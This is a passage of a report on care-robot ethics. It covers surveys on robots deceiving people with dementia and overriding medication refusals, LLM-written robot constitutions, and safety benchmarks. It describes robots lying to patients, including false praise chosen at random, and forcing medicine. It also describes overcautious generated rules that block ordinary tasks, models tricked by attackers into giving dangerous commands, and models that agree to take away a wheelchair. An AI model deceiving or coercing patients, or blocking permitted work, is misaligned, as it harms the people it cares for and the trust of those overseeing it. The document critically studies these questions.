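| Laypeople's own views | 0.0553 | 0.0000 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

At the usual 0.05 significance level, only the ethics of care showed a difference between the scenarios after one mistake. After serious mistakes, every theory except social justice theory showed one. In each of these cases, respondents were less willing to deceive the older adult than the child.

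These tests compare the two scenarios within each theory, not the theories with each other. The p-value of 0.002 for utilitarianism means that experts applying it treated pills and games differently. It doesn't mean that utilitarianism is stricter about deception than Kantian ethics, which has a higher p-value. A theory that forbids deception in both scenarios, or permits it in both, would show no difference. The p-values also don't show how many respondents would deceive the older adult.

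Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores anyone who gave the same answer for both scenarios and checks whether the rest mostly differ in the same direction. Suppose six experts would deceive the child but not the older adult, and nobody would do the reverse. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03125. This is exactly the p-value for the ethics of care after one mistake, so that result appears to depend on six people. A strict correction for the study's twelve tests would lower the significance cut-off to about 0.004. Only three results would pass it, all for serious mistakes: laypeople's views, utilitarianism and the ethics of care.

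Before running the tests on the experts' answers, Chen and colleagues removed the "uncertain" ones, which made up 22% of answers about pill sorting and 38% of those about the game. Removing them makes the theories look more decisive than they are. Anyone who wants to program a Kantian robot would benefit from knowing where experts can't tell what Kantian ethics implies, such as whether to let a child win at Connect Four.

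Risk could plausibly explain the difference, but the scenarios also differ in the person's age and the kind of deception. Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (*From HHI to HRI*, 2023) report that the team later surveyed laypeople about playing the board game with an adult and teaching a child to swim, partly to separate the effect of age. They also say that the surveys concern how humans treat other humans, and that it is largely an open question whether the answers apply to robots.

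### Leaving deception to chance

The team nevertheless used the answers to program Nao. Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot that responds to a sorting mistake as follows:

1. Someone chooses one of the five theories, or laypeople's views, before the session.
2. The robot classifies the person's performance as acceptable or poor and her mood as calm or frustrated.
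3. It looks up the most similar case in the survey data for the chosen theory.
4. It chooses between truth and deception at random, with probabilities taken from the survey.
5. It chooses a gesture that fits, again at random.

In the example, the robot, Nao, uses the utilitarian cases. The older adult has just made a mistake but is calm and doing acceptably overall. Nao chooses at random and selects deception, so it makes a happy movement as if she had sorted the pill correctly.

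Two yes-or-no features allow only four situations, so finding the most similar case is easy. But neither feature records which pill she put in the wrong place, or whether anyone will check the box before she takes it. False praise is much more dangerous when the box holds a double dose of a blood thinner than when a vitamin is misplaced.

The random choice is a bigger problem. If 30% of respondents would deceive her when she makes a mistake, the robot has a 30% chance of doing so each time. After ten mistakes, the chance that it has deceived her at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, although 70% of respondents were against it every time. Even a robot using the Kantian cases would sometimes deceive her if a few experts thought Kant would allow it, although Kant made no exception for benevolent lies.

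When experts disagree about what a theory implies, some of them have probably misapplied it or imagined a different situation, and neither is a reason to deceive the patient three times in ten. A lottery would give some weight to the views of the 30% in the minority, which would never count if the robot always followed the majority. Lotteries are often a fair way to treat people who have equal claims, but the respondents have no claim on what the robot tells her.

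Random praise also defeats the purpose of the training, because she can't learn from praise that sometimes follows a mistake. The robot could instead encourage her truthfully by telling her that half the pills are in the right place and offering to go through the others with her. Chen and colleagues use chance to avoid repetitive behaviour, which is a good reason to vary Nao's gestures but not whether it tells the truth.

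### Sparing someone a painful truth

The case for deception is stronger when someone can't retain the truth. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 169 people about Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks her robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon.

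More than half of the respondents called this deceptive, but the average rating was 22.7 on a scale from −100 (disapprove) to 100 (approve). Opinions varied widely. The most common justification was that the lie prevented harm, and only ten people wrote that nothing could justify it. Other respondents gave an average of −74.6 to a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest, so people don't treat all deception by robots alike. However, in the story, Maria would ask again if the robot ignored her, and the story didn't include the option of changing the subject.

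A utilitarian can defend this lie easily, because the truth would hurt Maria and she would soon forget it. The usual deontological objection is that people are the best judges of what they need to know, so withholding the truth treats them as less than equals. In *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, Carter rejects this objection without relying on outcomes alone, arguing that respecting people means respecting them as they are, including their ability to retain and act on information. Insisting on the truth with someone who can't retain it treats an ability she has lost as more important than the ones she still has.

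Carter's example is Garth, who keeps asking for his dead husband although he went to the funeral. People with dementia often remember how a conversation made them feel for longer than what anyone said. If carers keep correcting Garth, he may build up grief without knowing where it comes from. Carers should first make sure that the belief is persistent and work out what he needs, because he may be asking for his husband when he feels unsafe. They should then try three responses in order:

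1. **Omission.** They don't contradict him, and meet the need in another way, for example by holding his hand or looking at family photographs with him.
2. **Distraction.** They suggest a walk or a cup of tea.
3. **Immersion.** They give an answer that fits his belief but stays as close to the truth as possible, such as "he can't be with us right now, but he loves you very much".

Carers shouldn't tell Garth a lie that would damage his trust or make him feel less safe, even if his need then goes unmet. Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* (2019) similarly advises acknowledging the feelings of people who ask often and grieve severely, then gently moving on to something they enjoy.

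A robot could follow Carter's order as ranked rules, but it would have trouble with the first task, working out what Garth needs. In Maria's case, it would have to try comforting and distracting her before saying anything about her husband coming home.

Carter's argument doesn't justify the lie to Mr. Smith. As far as the example shows, he can remember and use accurate information, and the lie is meant to change what he does, not to spare him grief. The argument doesn't justify hiding Edith's pill either. Not contradicting her fear of poison would respect her view of the world, but putting the pill in her jam would exploit the fact that she can't see it there.

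### The case against kind lies

People with memory problems disagree about whether others should lie to them. For *Telling 'a good' or 'white lie'*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 unpaid carers. Some of those with memory problems wanted the truth in every situation, although a few softened their view when they considered how much distress it could cause. Others accepted a "good lie" to prevent distress, provided that the person telling it knew them well and they were unlikely to notice. Some also said that the idea of others lying to them made them feel more vulnerable and less in control.

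*Care That Matters* (2026), a study of dementia care, describes an assistant nurse who mixed a resident's medicine into yoghurt without telling the resident. Another resident wanted to leave the home to look for her husband, who had died several years earlier, and was told that he was at the cottage with their son. Assistant nurses reported feeling forced to lie because families had already hidden the truth. A lie that one person tells out of kindness can therefore commit everyone else who talks to the resident, including a robot, to keeping it up.

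*Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* (2025) connects such lies to "social death", in which people stop treating someone as a participant in life. The study found that well-meant deception reinforced this by treating people with dementia as unable to understand what was happening to them. Carter would reply that constant correction can also exclude people. Both can be right, because someone who forgets a death within an hour is in a different position from someone whose family never told her she was moving into a home.

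Deception can also affect people who weren't deceived. In *Against Offering “Faux Codes”*, Milliken and Leiter (2025) object to a proposal that doctors secretly agree with a patient not to attempt resuscitation while her record still lists her for it. They argue, among other things, that this would damage public trust in health care and affect nurses and trainees. These harms would probably be greater if a robot lied, because a family that caught it would have reason to doubt every robot with the same software, whereas they might blame a nurse's lie on that nurse alone.

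*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that deception in a robot's design can be ethical if the developers mean well and the deception leaves people better off without breaching trust. This is a reasonable general principle, but somebody has to check whether those conditions hold. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to say that she feels betrayed, so the people who chose to deceive her will often be the only ones judging the results.

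### Can a robot know when to lie?

Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that good carers change their approach as dementia progresses. In the early stages, they may help someone keep track of the date and where she is. Later, the same reminders can upset her. A robot would need to know which approach suits each person, and her abilities may change from day to day. A lie can also stop working if the robot repeats it too often, and it is unclear whether people would accept a robot that could invent new ones.

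Cox and colleagues add that carers sometimes deceive people because they are short of time or staff. A robot should make such deception less necessary, since it can answer the same question forty times without losing patience. This is a good reason for robots not to copy everything human carers do.

They also cite four conditions that the philosopher Andreas Matthias set for lies by robots in health care: a lie should serve the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. The lie to Mr. Smith might meet the first condition but would fail at least the second and fourth, because it reduces his control over his own decisions and works only if he doesn't know about it. Maria's case is harder, because the truth would give her little more control than the lie does.

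A robot can also mislead people about itself. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia interacting with robots. One woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy. Other people became distressed because they couldn't give a robotic cat what it seemed to want. The lie to Mr. Smith depends on a similar response, because a threat to the robot will motivate him only if he cares what happens to it.

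Wang and colleagues distinguish these cases from willing pretence, where someone knows the cat is a machine but enjoys treating it as real. They consider deception a problem when the person isn't aware of pretending. Even then, they would accept it if the therapeutic benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, though they leave open who should decide this. They recommend mentioning that the robot is a machine when introducing it, for example by pointing out its sensors. If someone later takes it for a living animal, carers can go along with this but shouldn't encourage it. Evidence about what people with dementia believe is weak because most of it comes from researchers and carers who watched them.

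In five Swedish dementia homes, care workers let residents decide for themselves what a robotic pet was. According to *Sociology of emotion and affect* (2025), an editorial that summarises the research, some residents thought the pet was real, some thought it was fake and others left the question open. A few became angry because they felt that staff had manipulated them into playing with a fake animal. Professional caregivers in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025) were stricter and objected to giving Pepper, a humanoid robot, the voice of someone the user loves. Carter, who ruled out carers pretending to be Garth's husband, would probably agree.

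One way to avoid guessing is to ask people while they can still answer. Casey and colleagues' participants had clear preferences, and one wanted to be told of any death while still at the current stage. A robot could record such a wish and follow it, just as Emma could tell hers to refuse her a third drink. But if Maria had asked to be told the truth whatever happened, a robot that followed her wish might have to tell her every afternoon that her husband was dead.

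## What people accept when a robot overrides a refusal

A care robot that follows a defensible rule still cannot help patients who refuse to have it in the room. Several research groups have therefore asked people how a robot should respond when someone refuses medicine. Most respondents were not patients, and most of the robots were hypothetical.

### Insisting on the medicine

Researchers in Portugal gave 524 adults, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, a story set in 2035 about Lena, who cares for Mrs M. at home. Mrs M. is physically ill but has a clear mind, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains why Mrs M. should take it, then either respects her decision or tells her she will have to take it anyway. The story ends before Lena uses any force.

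The eight versions varied in whether Lena was a human nurse or a robot, whether she respected or overrode the refusal, and whether her explanation stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it. Each participant read one randomly chosen version and rated Lena from 1 to 7. The last column gives partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that Lena's decision explains after accounting for the other factors.

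| Rating | Respected refusal | Overrode refusal | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 8.2% |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 24.6% |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 1.6% |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 1.3% |

Participants' acceptance of the human's and the robot's behaviour did not differ significantly, whichever decision Lena made, although the researchers had expected them to accept the human's more. Participants did find the human slightly warmer (4.28 against 3.98) and held her much more responsible (4.44 against 3.30). Whether Lena was a human or a robot explained 11.6% of the variation in responsibility ratings.

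Respecting the refusal therefore made Lena much more likeable but slightly less trustworthy. The wording of her explanation affected only trustworthiness. When she stressed the benefits, her trustworthiness score was 5.54 if she overrode the refusal and 5.01 if she respected it. When she stressed the harm, her decision made no difference to that score.

Overriding a refusal received an average acceptance rating of 4.54, above the midpoint of the scale, so participants didn't condemn it. The acceptance scale also included items on whether Lena was nice and sympathetic, so it partly measured warmth. The researchers recruited participants through social media and acquaintances. The participants' average age was 39, and only 11.5% had ever needed care themselves.

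### Using force

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used an earlier, harsher version of the story. A doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse has reason to think the medicine isn't strictly necessary, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor. Participants rated the nurse on ten items, such as whether the action was morally right or inhumane, again from 1 to 7.

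| Participants | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo, Finland | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | About 0.72 |

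(For the last experiment, the paper reports 1.44. Judging by the accompanying test statistic, that figure adds up the gaps for the two kinds of doctor, so their average is about 0.72.)

People judged a robot more harshly than a human for the same use of force, but by less than one point. They generally rated the two about equally for respecting the refusal. The extra penalty for a robot that used force explained 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings, and the decision to use force or respect the refusal explained 3% to 17%.

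The Portuguese experiment found no such penalty, perhaps because its robot insisted but did not use force. People may care much more about who holds a patient down than about who tells her to take her medicine. This is a guess, because the stories also differ in other ways, such as the doctor's order.

The doctor's order makes the results harder to interpret, because a nurse who respects the patient's refusal also disobeys the doctor. Participants may have been rewarding independence as well as respect for autonomy. They rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for forcing the medicine than for disobeying, but preferred a competent one to disobey. They preferred the robot not to use force whether it was competent or not.

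Whatever the nurse had decided, participants also gave lower ratings when the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, even though the story didn't connect the death to the decision. Neither kind of rule supports the lower ratings, because the death doesn't change what the nurse did or could have expected.

Averaged over human and robot nurses, participants in every experiment rated forced medication lower than respecting the refusal, and they preferred competent human nurses not to use force. *Can robots have morals?*, the University of Helsinki's summary for the public, is therefore too strong when it states that people accept forced medication by human nurses.

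None of these stories involves a patient who will probably die without the medicine, as the man who refuses an antibiotic in MedEthEx's training cases will. Laakasuo and colleagues' nurse doubts that the medicine is needed, and Mrs M.'s illness isn't specified. Respecting a refusal is easy when it risks so little harm, so the ratings don't show what people would want when a duty to respect autonomy and a duty to save life conflict.

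### What a robot may do about Annie

In 2016 Robohub invited readers to judge the case of Annie, an older woman who refuses the medicine that her home robot brings. The researchers behind the case later put it to people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept 223 responses, half of them from people aged 34 or under. They wanted rules that almost everyone accepts and that a programmer could build into a robot.

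Each respondent considered eight versions of the case, in which skipping the medicine would cause different illnesses. The researchers measured the severity of each illness by its disability weight, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The illnesses ranged from mildly impaired vision, at 0.003, to acute schizophrenia, at 0.778.

Respondents chose which of 12 actions the robot could take. Six concerned Annie's autonomy: accepting her decision, asking again, refusing her other orders, cutting off entertainment such as television, blocking her way, and restraining her to give the medicine by force. The other six concerned her privacy and ranged from doing nothing to texting people on a list she couldn't change.

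Agreement among respondents was moderate. When they ranked the actions by how much each invaded autonomy, Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.64. For privacy, it was 0.37. In about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than 75% of respondents agreed on whether the action was permissible. Different views about which actions were most invasive did not explain the lower agreement in the other combinations.

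In the researchers' regression, the estimated average share of respondents who allowed an action affecting autonomy rises from 32% for the mildest illness to 43% for the worst. For privacy, it rises from 45% to 67%. Respondents seem to have been more willing to let a serious illness justify telling other people than controlling Annie, although the difference between the two increases just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

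The researchers derived five rules:

1. Always ask again.
2. Never restrain the patient.
3. If refusal would lead to acute schizophrenia, always do something.
4. For the three most severe illnesses, record the refusal and tell the doctor, someone the patient trusts, or both.
5. For the four mildest illnesses, don't restrict the patient's freedom.

The ban on restraint is a deontological rule, whereas the rule about telling the doctor depends on the consequences of refusal. The researchers fixed rules only where most respondents agreed, which is more sensible than the pill-sorting robot's lottery. But 75% agreement is far below the near-unanimity they wanted. All eight illnesses were non-fatal, so the survey does not support the ban on restraint in cases where Annie would otherwise die.

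The researchers think people disagreed partly because they imagined different robots and circumstances, and expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular place. Details can change people's answers, as ownership did in the poll about Emma's drink. But the residents, relatives and staff of a real care home have different interests, which could just as well reduce agreement.

### Asking residents and carers

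Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80, and read them a story about a robot that medicates a patient by force. The residents mostly reacted with aversion and fear, and many thought so hard about the patient's lost autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some found force by a human worse because she would know what she was doing, but many said they could at least ask her for her reasons. A robot that can't explain an order or pass on an objection lacks this advantage, even if it follows a good decision rule.

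Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a milder refusal. They asked 23 people connected with a nursing home, including five residents, about a robot that reminds residents of therapy sessions and walks them there. Every group said the robot must finally accept a refusal. Carers, therapists and relatives wanted it to try to motivate the resident first, but the residents didn't stress this. One therapist said staff always try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could tell whether more encouragement would help. The carers also saw limits to autonomy, and one said that safety comes first when a resident who can't judge the danger wants to walk back alone.

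In South Korea, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, consulted 25 medical staff, including nurses, and 22 care workers. The researchers told them about Mr K, who ignores a robot's reminders because his lunchtime medicine makes him very sleepy. Both groups opposed giving up at once. Many suggested offering the medicine at least three times, then recording the refusal and notifying medical staff or a guardian. Kim and colleagues designed their robot, Dori, to stop after three prompts and send a record to family and medical staff. If that record leaves out the sleepiness, the doctor won't learn that Mr K may need a different medicine.

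Medical staff tended to say that a robot should immediately stop filming a man in the bathroom if he tells it to, but care workers were less willing to say so. Kim and colleagues based Dori's ethical settings on the care workers' answers, because the robot would take over part of their job. Older people would have to live with those settings, but none took part in these interviews.

In *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (2026), a study without robots, residents trusted human staff to respect a refusal, and one care worker said "we can't force them". Staff recalled that they used to treat a refusal as grounds for an incident report. A robot that overrode refusals would therefore take away a freedom that these residents already have.

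These small studies support the main findings from the online samples, that a robot may ask again but should not use force. They add practical details, such as how often to ask and whether the patient can get an explanation. They also suggest caution about letting younger people speak for older ones. In *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, an online survey of 235 people, Generation Z reported more fear of care robots than Generation X and Baby Boomers did. All generations were more willing to let a robot manage medicines than bathe or dress someone. Carers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) also rated robots differently by task, with those that help patients into bed lowest, partly because they seemed risky.

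### How much approval should count

Such evidence can help a care home predict whether residents will trust a robot, tolerate it or refuse to have it near them, but even this prediction is uncertain because reading about Lena is different from having her at the bedside every morning. In the Portuguese experiment, overriding a refusal made her seem slightly more trustworthy, but some of the Finnish residents said they wouldn't trust a robot that did so.

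The ratings can't show which rule is right. If most people approved of forcing medicine on Mrs M., a deontologist would still say she has the right to refuse it. A consequentialist would ask how it affected her health and happiness, which strangers' ratings don't measure. Approval matters to the consequentialist mainly as a sign of likely effects, since a resident who fears her robot is worse off and may avoid its help.

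A stronger argument for giving approval moral weight of its own is that people who can't escape a rule have a claim to some say in it. Edith can't easily leave the care home or send the robot away, so she has to live with its rules at every meal. According to the Annie survey paper, asking people also resembles the way societies settle their norms, and it produces rules anyone can inspect. These are good reasons to ask Edith and her neighbours, but much weaker reasons to follow the views of 223 Americans, most of whom will never meet the robot.

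Majority opinion also protects minorities poorly, because people who never expect to develop schizophrenia, for example, lose little by approving restrictions on those who might. Respondents mostly agreed that the robot shouldn't confine Annie or cut off her television to prevent neck pain, but they no longer agreed when the illness was severe depression, severe Parkinson's disease or acute schizophrenia. Annie doesn't have the illness when she refuses, and nothing in the story suggests that she can't decide for herself. Under the Mental Capacity Act, carers would have to presume that she can.

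A minority may also want a robot to do more. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. Of the 32 people who tried all three, 17 preferred automatic records that they could undo, 12 preferred to confirm each record, and three preferred a fully automatic version. On a five-point scale for autonomy and control, the fully automatic version scored 3.14 and the version with an undo option scored 4.01. But several of the 11 older people interviewed for the study liked full automation because it put less strain on their memory and hands. A design that followed the majority would make someone with a tremor press small buttons several times a day.

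Some groups may reject care robots altogether. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (2025), most participants strongly objected to robots caring for older people, which they saw as a violation of family values. A national average could easily hide that objection. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* (2026), Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues found that 116 older people and carers in Switzerland had varied reasons for accepting or rejecting the robot.

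A care home could reduce these problems by using surveys to choose default settings, letting residents change them, and protecting some rights, such as freedom from force, whatever the majority thinks. Some residents, however, no longer expect a choice. In the Finnish interviews, a few residents who needed the most care objected less to forced medication because they supposed they "would get used to anything". Their resignation is weak evidence that a rule allowing forced medication is acceptable.

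## Care robots that run on language models

Surveys are a slow way to get human judgements into a robot. A language model already contains many of them, because it learns from text people wrote, including arguments about medicine, duty and old age. A *vision-language model* also handles images, so a robot can send it a picture of Edith's room and get back a plan. Google DeepMind released one in July 2026, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a high-level brain for robots. It talks with people, plans a task and passes each step to another model that moves the robot's body.

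### Where the rules come from

Some of the rules come from training. In a method called Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, have the model criticise and revise its own answers according to them, and then train the model on the results. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces how Anthropic's list for its model Claude has changed. The first version consisted of short, precise rules from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the current version, Anthropic favours broad values and good judgement over rigid rules, and gives arguments for everything it asks of the model.

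The robot's builder can add written instructions to the prompt, the text that the model receives with every request. A list of such rules is also called a *constitution*. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) reproduces one with 63 rules for a robot planner. They range from a specific ban on touching live wires without insulation to a broad rule against actions that could cause people "harm or discomfort". A care home could add "Never put medicine in food" in a few seconds.

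Separate software can also check what the model proposes before the robot does it. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a prompt may not be enough. In a simulation, a drone searches for a victim and a wheeled robot drives to the position it reports. The drone hasn't reported that position when the model makes its plan, so no instruction in the prompt can confirm that the destination is safe. Similarly, a plan made at seven to give Edith her pill at eight could become wrong if her doctor changes the prescription in between.

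Rules in ordinary language leave more to interpretation than hand-coded duties or utilities. The Andersons' notification principle always gives the same answer for the same scores, and a programmer can make it protect autonomy more by changing a number. The phrase "harm or discomfort" has no such number. It could cover a missed pill, a frightening argument about the pill, or the pill's bitter taste, and the model has to decide which matters most.

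This looseness is also an advantage. The Andersons' eldercare robot couldn't tell a refused vitamin from refused insulin, but a language model can do so without anyone specifying the difference. It could also make sense of Mr K's complaint that his lunchtime medicine makes him sleepy.

### Generating a robot constitution

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall this remark and point out that language models have removed the obstacle. Their team at Google DeepMind had models write the rules too:

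1. The process starts with a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes it.
3. The first model invents situations and instructions to go with the new picture, some desirable and some not.
4. It writes rules against the undesirable instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
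5. A merging step goes through thousands of such rules and keeps a rule only if it adds something new and creates no ethical conflict with the others.

The merging step doesn't remove every conflict. In one constitution made this way, rule 1 requires the robot to always prioritise people's safety and well-being, and rule 17 requires it to obtain consent before any action. These rules conflict when Edith refuses. Rule 6, on seeking guidance from human supervisors, could resolve the conflict, but only if the model classifies her refusal as unfamiliar or complex.

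Sermanet and colleagues also amend rules automatically. A language model invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and repeats the process. For example, a robot that may not injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm instead.

That amendment turns a prohibition into an instruction to compare outcomes. The same could happen to "Never put medicine in food". A model revising the rule would soon generate the case of a resident who will die without her pill, and add an exception for serious harm. After a few more rounds of revision, the rule might permit hiding a pill whenever that seemed best on balance. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use, and a reviewer in a care home should look for this kind of change.

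### Scores with and without a constitution

The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions based on pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable or, when given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements.

In a second, "adversary" mode, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution if it has one. This imitates a model with bad values or one that somebody has tampered with. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

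| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

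Most of the paper's headline improvement, from 58.6% to 84.3%, comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the constitution with the best average score gained only 4.1 points over having none. This comparison is also uneven because, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, the question about desirability is more ambiguous than the one about violations.

General rules did well as long as the model was well behaved. The two-line "Good Person" constitution had the highest normal score in the table, but it lost 27.5 points in adversary mode, whereas the longest constitution lost only 6.8. Sermanet and colleagues explain this with the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without any idea of what is good. The same is true of "Never put medicine in food", whereas "Do what is best for Edith" works only as well as the model judges what is best for her.

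Specific rules also have drawbacks. The longest constitution runs to roughly 50,000 words, which would slow the robot down and which few nurses would read, though a 32-rule version about a twenty-fourth as long still averaged 82.3%. Narrow rules can also block reasonable actions. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Another generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, which could keep a care robot from entering Edith's room when she calls for help.

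Five rounds of amendment raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds made Asimov's laws perform worse in both modes.

A smaller experiment tested whether a second model could serve as a safety check. The second model judged dangerous commands that attackers had tricked another model into giving in seven driving situations. Without a constitution or special prompting, it judged five of the seven correctly. It got all seven right when the prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. It also got all seven right with some constitutions, but only six with a constitution of 768 rules. Seven cases are too few to show which method is best, but a second check can evidently be useful without hundreds of rules.

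### Understanding a limit and keeping to it

Google DeepMind's successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and several smaller models. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The models have to identify the danger, then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three large models identified the type of danger in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Accuracy at recognising danger was lower on videos, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

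The models did worst at applying written limits to pictures. A prompt might state that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kg and ask the model to point to objects the robot can safely handle. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. More reasoning time generally helped, and training a Gemini robotics model on 200 further examples brought its violation rate below that of every other model tested. Still, a written weight limit can fail because the model doesn't apply it, while a hand-coded one fails only if the robot gets the weight wrong.

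These models are now more than a year old. Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its July 2026 release. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents it as a test of how well a model supervises a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether the model can refuse tasks that break operating limits, stop the robot in an emergency, withhold tasks the robot probably can't do, and ask a human when instructions are unclear. The last ability is close to escalation.

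Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It halts a humanoid robot when someone is close and resumes work once the area is clear. That is sensible in a warehouse, but a care robot has to come close to a person to hand them a glass of water. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as the first example.

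*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for certifying robots, describes a more typical request in a care home, where a resident says, "Give me my insulin." Eide and Holt want the robot to recognise that it isn't authorised to give medicine, decline without upsetting him, call a nurse and record what happened. They cite the violation rates in ASIMOV-2.0 as proof that current models fail at this. But that test had models point to objects in pictures, so it is weak evidence of how they would answer the resident.

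### Taking away someone's wheelchair

Robots can also harm people by following instructions exactly. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested how language models responded to robot tasks involving people with different identities, and to dangerous or illegal instructions. All four models in the safety test accepted an instruction to take away a user's mobility aid. In the discrimination tests, model output labelled "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "able-bodied" people.

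Moving Edith's wheelchair away from her bed can be harmless, for example if a nurse wants to stop her tripping over it at night. But if Edith can't get around without it, removing it may count as restraint under the Mental Capacity Act. A robot needs information about who gave the order, whether Edith agreed and how she will get to the toilet. If it lacks this information, it should leave the wheelchair where she can reach it and ask.

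The first version of Azeem and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2024, and the leading models have changed several times since. *Inspect Robots* (2026), published in October, tests six recent models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model controlled a real two-armed robot and received each of four unsafe instructions 20 times, for a total of 480 trials. The instructions are named "doll", "burner", "toaster" and "brick", so they don't seem to repeat the test with the mobility aid.

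Another paper from the same month, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), reports as its main finding that refusal by a language model "does not survive robot control". A care home therefore shouldn't assume that a robot is safe because the chatbot version of its model refuses to take away a wheelchair. Somebody has to repeat the test with the model connected to the robot.

### ElliQ's limits

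ElliQ, a companion robot shaped like a desk lamp, runs on language models and is already in people's homes. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, designed it for older people who live alone, and Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the documents that guided ElliQ's design. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, one as its chief executive.

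On its own initiative, ElliQ can offer to set up a call, as well as track medicines and alert a caregiver. It can't access or manage financial data, even if the user asks. Some of its other powers depend on who sets the goal:

- ElliQ negotiates wellness goals with the user.
- If a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ promotes it only after the user agrees.
- If the user connects ElliQ to health professionals, they can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions.

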